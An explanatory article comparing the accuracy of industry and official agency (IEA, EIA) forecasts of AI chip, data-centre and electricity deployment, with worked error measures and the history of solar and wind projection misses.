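# Accuracy of industry and official forecasts of AI and compute deployment

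## The two kinds of forecast and how accuracy is measured

Forecasts of AI and compute deployment estimate how much AI hardware, data-centre capacity and electricity will be in use in the future. Most come from industry or public agencies. Firms that design AI chips, build data centres and rent out computing power publish plans, spending figures and sales expectations. The public projections come chiefly from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. The question here is which kind of forecast has been more accurate, and in what circumstances.

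Forecast errors matter most for electricity grids. A large AI data centre can be ready in 12 to 24 months, while new power plants and transmission lines usually take three to seven years, according to *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A utility therefore has to commit money before it knows which data centres will be built. Someone pays for idle equipment if the forecast is too high, and the region runs short of power if it is too low. Governments that restrict chip exports need similar forecasts to estimate how much computing power a country would otherwise buy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chip versions made for China brought in around 15% of AI-chip sales at Nvidia, the largest seller, while their export was legal. AI policy more broadly also depends on these forecasts, since the stock of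 chips limits how many large models developers can train and how widely they can run them.

### Who makes the forecasts

An industry-sourced forecast is a forecast, plan, target or cost expectation stated by firms that make, build or buy the technology, or by their trade bodies. Meta's plan for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a typical example. Xie and colleagues record that Meta announced the campus in December 2024 at 2 gigawatts (GW) and raised the plan to 5 GW in 2026.

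An official forecast comes from a government or intergovernmental agency. In 2025 the IEA projected in the Base Case of *Energy demand from AI* that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030. A year later, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projected 950 TWh for 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025.

Banks, consultancies and research firms form a separate group, market analysts. In March, September and December 2024, the consultancy McKinsey published forecasts of US data-centre capacity through 2030, each higher than the last. A consultancy neither builds data centres nor answers to a government, so this comparison does not count its forecasts as industry or official ones.

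Some forecasts are hard to classify as industry or official. The IEA reports that capital expenditure (capex) by the largest technology companies, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, passed $400 billion in 2025 and is likely to rise a further 75% in 2026. An official agency published that growth figure, but it concerns the companies' own budgets, so anyone scoring it has to trace it back to whoever first stated it.

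### Plans, targets, guidance, projections and forecasts

The terms plan, target, guidance, projection and forecast are often treated as synonyms, which causes much of the disagreement over accuracy. A plan is what a firm intends to build if it gets the permits, power and money. A target is a level that someone has committed to reach, and it may be set high on purpose. Guidance is a company's public statement of its expected spending or revenue for a coming period. A projection is what would follow from stated assumptions, such as unchanged policy. A forecast, in the strict sense, is what its author expects to happen.

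The distinctions affect how to interpret a missed forecast. In *Renewable Energy Projections for Climate Change Mitigation*, al Irsyad, Halog and Nepal (2017) used "target" and "projection" interchangeably, reasoning that governments usually base targets on projections. A shortfall can then mean either that the model was bad or that the government did not follow through, and they had to build an extra measure to tell the two apart.

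The agencies object to having their long-range work scored as prediction. In a Q&A about the *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), the IEA said that its main annual report "is not, and has never been, a forecast", and it repeats the point about its current scenarios in the *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026). In the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the EIA renamed its Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warned readers not to take it for the most likely case.

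The objection has some merit, because the EIA's main case generally assumes that current law will not change and that tax credits will lapse on schedule. The *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains that the agency's projections for renewable energy were too low because Congress extended the wind and solar credits several times. This error follows from the current-law assumption, so it is not evidence that the agency's staff expected the credits to lapse.

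People plan on these numbers whatever they are called. The EIA lists governments, industry and trade associations among the users of its outlook. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* (2025) documents that many newspapers reported one scenario from the IEA's 2025 outlook, based on current policies, as the agency's view of the future. The agencies also compare their projections with outcomes. The EIA publishes periodic audits of its old projections, and the IEA noted that data-centre demand grew by 17% in 2025, "in line with IEA projections". It is hard for an agency to take credit for accurate projections while disclaiming inaccurate ones, and this is the central issue in the long dispute over the IEA's solar scenarios.

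It is reasonable to score a projection as a planning number, which tests how well it served the people who relied on it, without treating the score as a measure of its author's judgement. The objection to scoring projections is also weaker for AI than for solar power. The IEA calls its data-centre figure a "central projection" and gives three sensitivity cases around it, named Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds, which is close to stating an expectation with a range. The objection does not apply to work that the agencies themselves call forecasts, such as the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* and the IEA's yearly electricity report, which looks five years ahead and is summarised in *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026).

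### Dollars, chips, gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Companies tend to give figures in dollars and gigawatts, while energy agencies tend to use terawatt-hours. Converting between these units takes several steps, and each step adds error.

Capex pays for buildings, servers and cabling as well as chips, so a forecast of capex does not directly give the number of chips. Even to convert a chipmaker's revenue into a number of chips, an analyst has to know the average price, the mix of models and the dates of the company's fiscal year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put sales of its Hopper generation outside China at 4 million chips for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI added up the revenue separately, got about $126 billion, and concluded that the average price was nearer $30,000.

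The word "chip" is ambiguous as well. Huang also gave a figure of 6 million chips for the next generation, Blackwell, through October 2025. He was counting pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell package holds two, so a customer counting packages would say 3 million. A forecast could be wrong by a factor of two because of this difference alone.

Chips differ in computing power too, so analysts convert them into units of a reference chip, usually Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100s. The measure uses nominal specifications, and real performance can differ. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's chips by its supplier Broadcom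 rose about 65% in number and doubled in computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. Forecasts of 65% and 100% growth would therefore both have been right if the first counted chips and the second counted computing power.

Gigawatts measure the rate at which equipment can draw electricity, and a figure may cover the chips alone, the whole data centre or its grid connection. An AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated maximum of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists chips totalling over 10 GW, which implies more than 20 GW for the data centres that house them. The grid connection is often larger still, as the IEA notes that data centres often oversize their connections at first and fill up with servers gradually.

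Terawatt-hours measure electricity used over time. A constant draw of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh in a year. Hyperion at 5 GW would use about 44 TWh a year at full power, and less in practice. The IEA's figure of 485 TWh for all data centres in 2025 equals an average draw of 55 GW. AI-focused data centres account for only part of that, but their electricity use grew faster, by 50% in 2025 against 17% for all data centres.

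Compute counts also depend on when chips are counted and whether they are attributed to their owner or their user. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, which may be some time before they run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers the compute that AI developers use, which differs from the compute they own because they rent much of it.

### The measures

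The basic measure is the signed percentage error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome. A positive error means the forecast was too high. Averaging these errors over many forecasts gives the mean percentage error, which shows bias, the tendency to forecast too high or too low. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a source that is far too high one year and far too low the next can show no bias. The mean absolute percentage error avoids this by dropping the signs before averaging. In an example from the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), the true value is 10 and three earlier projections were 11, 12 and 13, so the errors are 10%, 20% and 30%, and their average is 20%.

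In that audit, the average absolute error for total US electricity sales was 7.4%, and 70.5% of the projections were too high. Unbiased projections would be too high about half the time, though the EIA notes that confirming a bias would take a formal test.

Two other measures apply to plans. The realisation ratio is the amount built or spent divided by the amount planned, and slippage is the delay between the announced date and the actual one. The Slovenian wind programme that al Irsyad and colleagues describe shows why both are needed. Slovenia installed 4 megawatts of wind turbines against a target of 8, and did so three years late. The slippage was three years. The realisation ratio was one half for capacity and zero for electricity, because the turbines had generated nothing.

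Here is an invented example, with three yearly outcomes and two sources. The units could be anything.

| Year | Outcome | Agency | Agency's error | Industry | Industry's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | −20% | 110 | +10% |
| 2 | 120 | 90 | −25% | 150 | +25% |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | −33% | 180 | +20% |
| Mean | | | −26% | | +18% |

Both sources are biased, in opposite directions. Each source's errors all have the same sign, so its mean absolute error is its mean error without the sign. This is 26% for the official forecasts and 18% for the industry forecasts, which are more accurate by this measure. If the industry forecasts were building plans, their realisation ratio over the three years would be 370 divided by 440, or 0.84.

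I would be wary of stopping there, an accountant might say, and rightly: 

the cost of a miss depends on its direction. In year 3 a utility that trusted industry would have 30 units standing idle, and one that trusted the agency would be 50 units short. Which is worse depends on what idle plant and shortages cost. A steady bias is also easier to live with than scatter. Anyone who had known both averages in advance could have scaled the forecasts to correct for them, and all six would then have landed within 10% of the outcome.

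Percentage errors are asymmetric. A forecast can be at most 100% too low, but there is no limit to how far it can be too high, so a forecast of half the outcome has an error of −50% and a forecast of double the outcome has an error of +100%. In a fast-growing field, this makes low forecasts look more accurate than high ones that are wrong by the same factor. The logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome gives both errors the same size, and the EIA uses it for prices, whose errors are asymmetric in this way. Percentage errors also stop being useful when the outcome is close to zero. The EIA's average error for US net imports of natural gas is 284.9%, largely because imports fell to zero and then turned negative.

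### What makes a comparison fair

Two forecasts can be compared only if they concern the same quantity in the same region. In *What's New* (2026), the EIA projects that servers in US data centres will use between 446 and 818 TWh in 2050. The IEA's figure of 950 TWh is for 2030 and covers all electricity used by data centres worldwide, not only by servers, so comparing it with the EIA's range would show nothing about either agency's accuracy.

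The vintage, or date of the forecast, must also match and stay fixed. If Hyperion does reach 5 GW, Meta's first figure of 2 GW will have been 60% too low, and scoring only the revised plan would hide that. The horizon, the time between the forecast and the date it is about, matters too, because company guidance for next year is easier to get right than an agency's projection for 2030. The EIA therefore reports the spread of its errors separately for each horizon, up to 15 years.

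A fair test also needs a settled outcome, and AI compute makes this requirement the hardest to meet. Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for chip sales run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If year 3 of the invented example were that uncertain, the true outcome could lie anywhere from 100 to 225. That range includes both forecasts, 100 and 180, so we could no longer say that industry's was more accurate. Counts of individual facilities are even patchier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) presents a dataset of over 500 systems that covers an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity. Even official energy statistics are revised after publication, and the EIA warns that these revisions change its accuracy scores.

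Finally, a forecast adds little unless it beats a simple extrapolation. In the invented example, suppose each source made its forecast for year 3 just after the result for year 2 came in. Repeating year 2's growth of 20% would have given 144, which is 4% below the outcome and much closer than either source's forecast. For real AI chips, the computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and that trend is the obvious benchmark. For data-centre electricity, repeating the 17% growth of 2025 for five years would give about 1,060 TWh in 2030, about 110 TWh more than the IEA projects. The 2030 outcome will show whether the IEA's allowance for bottlenecks made its projection more accurate than the trend.

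Even a test that meets all these conditions does not compare two fully independent forecasts. Agencies often build on company data and buy other private work. The EIA, for example, takes its economic growth paths from a model by S&P Global, a commercial analysis firm. When an agency and a company agree, they may have used the same figures. The outcome data used to judge forecasts also come partly from industry. Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips starts from Nvidia's reported revenue, so a mistake about prices or product mix would distort the measured accuracy of both agency and company forecasts.

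## Why a producer's forecast could be better or worse than an agency's

A chipmaker knows its own orders, costs and designs months before an agency can learn of them. Accounting research gives some idea of how much such inside knowledge helps a forecaster, because a company's managers and outside analysts often both forecast its annual earnings per share. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) found that managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that were hard for outsiders to anticipate, for instance when the firm had excess capacity or was making a loss. Analysts were more accurate when the firm's fortunes moved with the wider economy. The two groups were about equally accurate when earnings followed the firm's industry.

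Those analysts did not work for public agencies, but the pattern probably applies to agencies too. A company should forecast its own spending better than the IEA can. Its advantage is much smaller for a national total, which also depends on rivals, power supply and the economy.

An outsider who has read a company's forecast may still not make a more accurate one. Trueman's *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy* starts from a common finding that managers' forecasts were at least as accurate as those analysts made afterwards, even though the analysts could see the managers' forecasts.

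Producers can also change the outcome. Bradshaw (2010) notes that managers influence both analysts' forecasts, through guidance, and the earnings they later report, through accounting choices, whereas GDP forecasters have no such control. Similarly, a company that forecasts $100 billion of capex and has the money can make the forecast come true by spending it. A forecast met this way is as useful to a utility that relies on it as one that reflects foresight.

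This control depends on how firmly the company has committed itself. Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, studied which announced expansions North American paper companies later abandoned. In a statistical supplement, they report that the strongest predictor was the lack of a stated date, which multiplied the odds of abandonment by about 30. Firms with small market shares also abandoned more projects, partly because more of their projects were on new sites.

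### Why producers' plans run high

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. When asked to suppose that everything went as badly as it could, they predicted 48.6 days, which was still too short. Buehler, Griffin and Ross also cite an earlier study in which professional engineers made the same mistake about overhauls of power station equipment.

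Further experiments showed why experience did not correct the error. People based their estimates on a story of how the task would go and attributed past delays to one-off causes. The bias disappeared when the experimenters had them connect past experience to the prediction. People predicting how long others would take made more use of past experience, and their estimates were too long. An outside forecaster may therefore be too pessimistic where an insider is too optimistic.

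Exaggeration can also be deliberate. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of public construction may understate cost and time to win political approval. AI developers have similar reasons to exaggerate, since they want to impress investors and governments that offer tax breaks. The temptation is greatest where overstating is easiest, as with requests for grid power, which developers can file with several utilities for a single project. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), written for an environmental advocacy group, adds that utilities have little reason to doubt the requests, since regulators let them earn a return on what they build.

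Signed contracts change these incentives. In the jurisdictions that London Economics International examined, large customers had to pay for a minimum of 50% to 85% of their contracted capacity, even if they used less. Some utilities also charge penalties for exceeding the contract, which discourages customers from asking for too little. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that such measures were taking shape across the country by September 2026. If they work, new requests will be less inflated than old ones, and a planner who applies the old discount will forecast too little demand.

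Managers may want to raise investors' expectations, but *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings* notes that they also want a reputation for accuracy. They may also issue forecasts to avoid lawsuits, according to HKUST (2016). A finance chief who expects investors to punish a missed forecast has a reason to forecast low for the next quarter. A gigawatt target for 2030 carries much less risk because no one can check it for years.

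Even honest, well-informed firms can all be wrong if each underestimates how much its rivals will build, an error economists call competition neglect. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2013), Greenwood and Hanson estimated it for dry bulk shipping, where a new ship takes 18 to 36 months to arrive. Orders rose from under 10% of the active fleet in December 2001 to over 75% in August 2008, and by 2011 lease rates had fallen most of the way back to their 2001 level. In the model that best fitted the data, shipowners anticipated only about half of their rivals' investment. They also expected 80% of a jump in demand to persist from one year to the next, but only 68% did.

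Data centre projections show signs of the same problem. London Economics International added up US projections for 2025 to 2030 and calculated that they would need 90% of the growth in the world's chip supply, though the United States accounted for less than half of chip demand. The calculation depends on a forecast of chip output that may be too low. If the calculation is roughly right, many of the plans could be feasible individually but not all together.

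Rivalry can also encourage firms to finish projects. Christensen and Caves found that unexpected announcements by rivals made paper companies more likely to abandon projects in less concentrated industries, but more likely to complete them in concentrated ones. A few hyperscalers dominate AI spending, so they may carry out more of their plans than the shipping record suggests, at least while they are racing one another.

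### What agencies gain and lose as outsiders

An agency can check that the parts of a forecast are consistent with each other. The EIA's model covers fuel supply, power plants and energy use across the whole US economy, so extra demand in one place has to be met by supply from somewhere else. Nobody has to check a sum of company plans in this way. The EIA also has no product to sell, and its model is open source. By law, as the EIA states in its 2026 outlook, its forecasts do not need the approval of any other federal official.

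The EIA's assumption that current laws will stay in force is a disadvantage if readers treat its results as forecasts. The statute requires only trends and forecasts "under various assumptions", and the EIA chose to assume the laws in force in December 2025 for most cases in its 2026 outlook. The main case therefore keeps the April 2024 federal limits on power-plant emissions, although the government proposed repealing them in June 2025, and the EIA included the repeal in a separate case.

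Large models are also slow to change. The EIA published no annual outlook in 2024 while it rebuilt its model. Latitude Media described the next one, published in April 2025, as abridged and reported that the agency was set to lose over 100 staff. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2025 Model Development* (2025) lists three new modules, for hydrogen, carbon capture, and oil and gas, but none for data centres. The 2026 edition did separate data-centre servers from other commercial computing. The EIA cites a consultants' study from April 2021 for its server modelling.

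Limited access to data also weakens the agency's forecasts. A 2024 survey of cryptocurrency mines, which are a type of data centre, ended early after two mining companies sued, as Kearney reported for Reuters. In March the EIA (2026) announced pilot studies covering 196 data-centre companies, each reporting on at least one site. The EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that replies had to be voluntary under the clearance it was using. On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of all data centres of 1 megawatt or more, about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Until that survey begins, the agency has to estimate much of what the companies already know.

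Agency forecasters may also consider one kind of error worse than the other. If an overestimate is three times as bad for them as an underestimate of the same size, their best choice is a number with only a one-in-four chance that the outcome falls below it. They will then deliberately make forecasts that are usually too low.

Auffhammer (2005), in *The Rationality of EIA Forecasts under Symmetric and Asymmetric Loss*, inferred from the EIA's errors the penalties that would explain them. For current-year electricity sales, the estimates imply that the penalty for forecasting too high was three to four times the penalty for forecasting too low. The estimates use only 18 usable observations, and Auffhammer's conversations with EIA staff suggested that the asymmetry came from individual modellers' habits rather than agency policy. The result does not extend to long horizons, since the EIA's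 2022 audit found that most of its electricity-sales projections were too high.

### Bias, spread and correction

These arguments concern two different faults. Optimism and one-sided penalties produce bias, while missing information mostly produces scatter. A standard formula adds them together:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. Bias is the average error, and variance is the average squared difference between each error and the bias. The standard deviation, or spread, is the square root of the variance.

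Suppose an industry source's forecasts are 30 units too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and an agency's are unbiased with a standard deviation of 35. The industry source's mean squared error is 30² + 10² = 1,000 and the agency's is 35² = 1,225, so the industry source is more accurate by this measure despite its bias.

| Invented forecast | Remaining bias | Spread | Mean squared error |
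|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, as published | +30 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Agency | 0 | 35 | 1,225 |
| Industry, stable bias subtracted | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Industry, varying bias, average subtracted | 0 | 41 | 1,700 |

If the bias is always 30, a user can subtract it, and industry's error falls to 100. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2013) similarly argue that an inaccurate forecast of company earnings can be useful if it differs from the outcome in a predictable way. The errors in the thesis predictions were somewhat predictable. The predictions were far too short, but their correlation with the actual times was 0.77, so students who predicted longer times usually took longer.

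In the last row of the table, the producer's bias still averages 30 but varies from one forecast to the next with a spread of 40. Subtracting 30 leaves a variance of 40² + 10² = 1,700, assuming the two sources of variation are independent, so the agency's forecast is more accurate. The two would be equally accurate if the bias had a spread of about 34.

A user also has to estimate the bias from past forecasts. If the bias is stable but there is only one past forecast, the corrected error is 200, not 100, because that forecast's error includes noise as well as bias. With four past forecasts, the corrected error is 125. AI forecasters have few completed years to learn from, and a firm's own record may not help much. Christensen and Caves tried six measures of a paper company's record of finishing announced projects, and none clearly predicted whether the company would finish its next one.

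### Combining the two forecasts

A user need not choose between the sources. The usual method is a weighted average, in which industry gets a weight w and the agency gets 1 − w. If both are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the variance of the combined error is

w² × industry's variance + (1 − w)² × agency's variance

The error variance of a weighted average of the two forecasts is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to the other's variance. The corrected industry forecast has a variance of 1,700 and the agency's has 1,225, so the best weight on industry is 0.42. The combined variance is then 712, well below either source's own. A plain average gives 731, which is almost as good.

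That small difference is typical. In their review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Wang, Hyndman and colleagues report that plain averages are hard to beat in practice because forecasters have to estimate the ideal weights from limited data. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before the difference in accuracy is meaningful.

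A plain average is less accurate than the better source alone when the other source is much worse. Averaging the agency's forecast with the industry forecast that scored 100 gives a score of 331, over three times worse than the industry forecast alone. If the two sources' errors are unrelated, a plain average is more accurate than either source only when the larger error variance is less than three times the smaller.

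Averaging two forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. A weighted average with two positive weights can be more accurate than both sources only if the correlation between their errors is below the smaller spread divided by the larger, which is 0.85 for spreads of 35 and 41. At a correlation of 0.5, the best achievable error rises from 712 to about 1,050. This matters for data centres because official estimates draw on commercial data. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), produced at a national laboratory with government funding, used data from the research firms Omdia, S&P Global and IDC, and drew on consultations with equipment makers and data-centre owners.

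Opposite biases partly cancel when forecasts are averaged. The invented agency forecasts of 80, 90 and 100 and industry forecasts of 110, 150 and 180 average to 95, 120 and 140, close to the outcomes of 100, 120 and 150. Where the biases do not cancel, the user can add a constant to the weighted average and estimate it along with the weights. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits Granger and Ramanathan with showing that this gives a smaller squared error than two alternatives without a free constant. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) points out that, with little data, correcting the average once is safer than correcting each source separately.

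### When insiders should do better

The theory yields five conditions that past forecasts can confirm or contradict:

1. The horizon is short. Producers' advantage should be largest over the next few quarters, when existing orders and building contracts settle much of the outcome, and should shrink after that.
2. The producer has committed money. Firms should complete more of the projects that have signed contracts, firm dates and equipment on order than of those they have only announced.
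3. The forecast concerns the producer's own actions. A company should beat an agency on its own capex or openings, but have little or no advantage on the whole market.
4. Errors cost the forecaster something. Contracted power and near-term guidance should be less inflated than free requests and distant targets. If only one kind of error brings a penalty, forecasts should lean the other way.
5. The bias is stable. A correction estimated from older forecasts should make newer ones more accurate. If it does not, an unbiased agency can win even with a much larger spread than the producer's.

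## Past forecasts of solar, wind and other energy technologies

Solar power is the standard example of official agencies underestimating a fast-growing technology. The IEA and the EIA have published solar projections for over two decades, and nearly all of those that researchers later checked were too low. The record for wind is more mixed. Producers of some other technologies, especially hydrogen, built far less than they promised.

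### What the retrospective studies found

Metayer and colleagues (2015) reviewed the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* from 1994 to 2014 for the Energy Watch Group, a network of scientists and parliamentarians that favours renewable energy. The 2010 outlook projected that the world would have 180 GW of solar panels in 2024, but it had them by January 2015, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. Al Irsyad and colleagues report that Metayer's team also found wind projections too low, and those for other renewables roughly right or too high. The team concluded that the IEA deliberately kept its figures low to justify high projections for fossil fuels. The errors alone can't establish that, since an honest forecaster with a poor model would have made the same ones.

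Auke Hoekstra of Eindhoven University of Technology drew the chart that made the IEA's underestimates of solar growth famous. It compares projections from the outlooks for 13 of the 16 years up to 2017 with the actual growth in solar installations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017). The chart shows the capacity added each year. This is a stricter test than total capacity, because existing panels make up much of any near-term total and hide errors in forecasts of new ones. The actual line rises steeply, while each projection starts near the latest point on it and then stays almost level.

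The gaps were large even in the short term. *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?* (Breyer, 2015) points out that the main scenario of the 2015 outlook assumed average additions of about 34 GW a year for solar and 40 GW for wind. Installers had added about 51 GW of wind the year before and were on course to add at least 50 GW of solar. In the 2018 outlook, the same scenario had solar additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Successive outlooks share a model and most of their assumptions, so Hoekstra's chart is better evidence of one persistent mistake than of thirteen independent ones.

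In *Looking the wrong way*, Gilbert and Sovacool (2016) assessed twelve years of EIA projections of US capacity and generation for six kinds of renewable technology. Most of the medium- and long-term projections were too low. Gilbert and Sovacool considered five possible explanations: how the EIA modelled state laws requiring renewable power, the expiry of tax credits, the model's structure, an assumption about burning biomass in coal plants, and the projected cost of new equipment. They thought the modelling of state laws was perhaps the most important thing to fix.

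Al Irsyad and colleagues covered more countries. They scored the EIA's main projections from 2005 to 2014 and EU countries' national plans for 2010 to 2014. The table gives their average errors for capacity over the first five years of each projection. A minus sign means the projection was too low.

| Technology | Average of all countries with data | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | −38% | −59% |
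| Wind | +17% | −40% |
| Hydropower | +2% | 0% |
| Geothermal | +36% | +8% |

The average wind error of 17% counts each country equally, so Malta, which built none of the turbines it had planned, weighs as much as Germany, where the error was −2%. Leaving out only Malta, Slovenia and Slovakia cuts the average to about 7%. The EU figures are also government targets, so they are weak evidence of whether an energy agency would have forecast wind too high. In the United States, wind came out well above the EIA's projections.

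Capacity was also easier to forecast than output. Governments expected more electricity from each turbine than they got, so their forecasts of wind generation were 27% too high on average, compared with 17% for capacity. In the first year of the solar plans, countries had more capacity than planned but generated slightly less electricity than planned.

### How a projection stays flat while the market grows

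Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then assumed that additions would stay close to that level. The yearly updates never fixed the underestimates because each new projection again assumed little growth. If additions grow by 38% a year, they are five times as large after five years, so a flat projection is 80% too low for that year. The next edition starts from a higher figure but is also flat, so its five-year projection is 80% too low as well.

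*Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that solar capacity grew by an average of 38% a year between 1998 and 2010. The IEA had predicted 16% to 32%. Differences of this size compound quickly. Over a decade, growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity by 5.7, while growth of 38% multiplies it by 25.

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey traced the flat projections to the idea that government policy drives nearly all solar growth. If the market grows only when support increases, steady support keeps annual additions flat. In the 2017 outlook, annual additions in 2040 almost doubled if governments renewed their existing policies instead of letting them expire, and roughly doubled again under more ambitious policies.

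Koomey objected that this leaves out changes in cost. The price of a mass-produced device tends to fall by a steady percentage each time the total ever made doubles, and for solar panels the fall has been 20% to 25%. The world had roughly 500 GW of solar in 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for two decades would multiply that by five, which is 2.3 doublings, so panels would become 40% to 49% cheaper. The projection therefore implied that buyers would install no more solar each year despite the lower price.

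The IEA was also slow to update the starting costs in its forecasts. A solar executive complained in PES, an energy trade magazine, that the agency put the cost of solar power in the United States and Europe at 23 to 24 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2012, two to three times the market price. An outdated starting cost makes a technology look uncompetitive in places where people are already buying it.

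Koomey suspected that the IEA's model also had hidden limits, such as a cap on how much wind and solar a grid can absorb. An earlier study Koomey co-wrote had found three levels of such limits in the EIA's model, which held back wind power even when the researchers added high carbon taxes to the model. Koomey had no direct evidence of similar limits in the IEA's model. In pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), Hoekstra complained that the agency would not let outsiders see how its model worked.

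### Do the agencies' replies hold up?

Both agencies respond that they were describing the consequences of existing policy, which then changed. The EIA (2016) gives US wind capacity as an example. In December 2008 it projected that capacity would reach 44 GW in 2014. Two months later Congress passed a stimulus act that extended the tax credits for wind, and in April 2009 the agency raised its projection to 66 GW, which matched actual capacity in 2014.

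This comparison is close to an experiment, because the same agency made both projections four months apart and the new law was the main change between them. It shows that a change in policy can account for a large miss, but it is a single case, chosen by the agency itself. The average US wind error of −40% covers ten editions of the outlook, including some published after the stimulus act. The misses were much bigger over longer periods. Yuen and Roach report in *Signs of Hope?* that US wind capacity in 2020 was 16 times the EIA's main projection from 2000 and four times its "high renewables" case.

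The policy defence also does not cover some of the causes. State renewable mandates were existing law, so a projection based on existing law should have captured them, but Gilbert and Sovacool found that the EIA modelled them badly. The EIA admitted in its 2016 reply that it had not anticipated the sharp fall in solar costs. Its latest audit, published in March 2026, lists falling costs and better performance alongside the tax credits and state mandates as reasons wind and solar growth exceeded its projections.

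The EIA seems to have underestimated change in general, which weakens the charge that it was prejudiced against renewables. The same audit shows that US production of natural gas and crude oil also grew faster than the agency projected, because drillers learned to extract both from shale much more cheaply. In some years gas production exceeded even the projection that assumed plentiful resources and rapid technical progress. Coal declined faster than projected.

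The IEA's forecast errors are harder to explain by policy changes, because the scenario in Hoekstra's chart assumed that governments would renew expiring policies. Hoekstra told pv magazine USA that blaming policy for the gap would mean governments had added large unplanned subsidies every year, which they did not always do.

Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, also defended the agency's projections in November 2015. He told journalists that those for hydropower and wind, which made up 95% of its renewables, were "on the dot", and that its solar projections were too in the scenario that assumed strong climate policy. The outlook published that week projected that wind additions would fall by about a fifth from the level just reached. Researchers at LUT University in Finland have since reviewed every outlook from 1993 to 2022. In a column for pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report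 that even the 2022 net-zero scenario projected that solar additions would peak at 657 GW a year, in 2040. The world added 593 GW of solar in 2024. The review also found that the outlooks had been largely accurate on total energy demand, which changes slowly.

The most telling evidence comes from a different IEA publication, its annual five-year outlook for renewables. The agency calls this outlook a forecast, so it cannot be defended on the grounds that scenarios are not predictions. In *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, Evans (2016) compared the 2013 to 2016 editions and found that they also projected roughly flat annual additions. The world added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity in 2015. The IEA then forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018, and 825 GW in all by the end of 2021, or about 138 GW a year.

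Renewable capacity additions came to about 193 GW in 2019 and 280 GW in 2020, based on figures in Evans (2021), *'Exceptional new normal'*. The IEA's 2016 "accelerated case", which allowed for faster growth, averaged only 177 GW a year. Paolo Frankl, who headed the agency's renewables division, had told reporters that growth depended on policy because existing market rules would not support renewables on low costs alone, but events went against that judgement.

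### The record since 2020

The IEA has since raised its forecasts sharply, at one point increasing its wind and solar forecast by 25% within six months. By 2025 it expected the world to add almost 4,600 GW of renewable capacity between 2025 and 2030, about twice the amount added from 2019 to 2024.

Even so, the forecast was 5% lower than the previous year's. According to its *Renewable electricity*, the IEA almost halved its forecast for US growth because the government was ending tax credits early and restricting projects on federal land. It also cut its forecast for China by 129 GW because the government had replaced fixed prices for new solar and wind farms with auctions. The critics were right that the agency had relied too heavily on policy, but policy does affect this market and can reduce its growth.

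In November 2026 the IEA forecast 3.6 terawatts (3,600 GW) of new solar for 2026 to 2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). That averages 600 GW a year, close to the 593 GW added in 2024. One long-range scenario in the agency's 2025 outlook holds additions at around 540 GW a year, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The IEA is therefore again forecasting average annual additions not much higher than recent ones.

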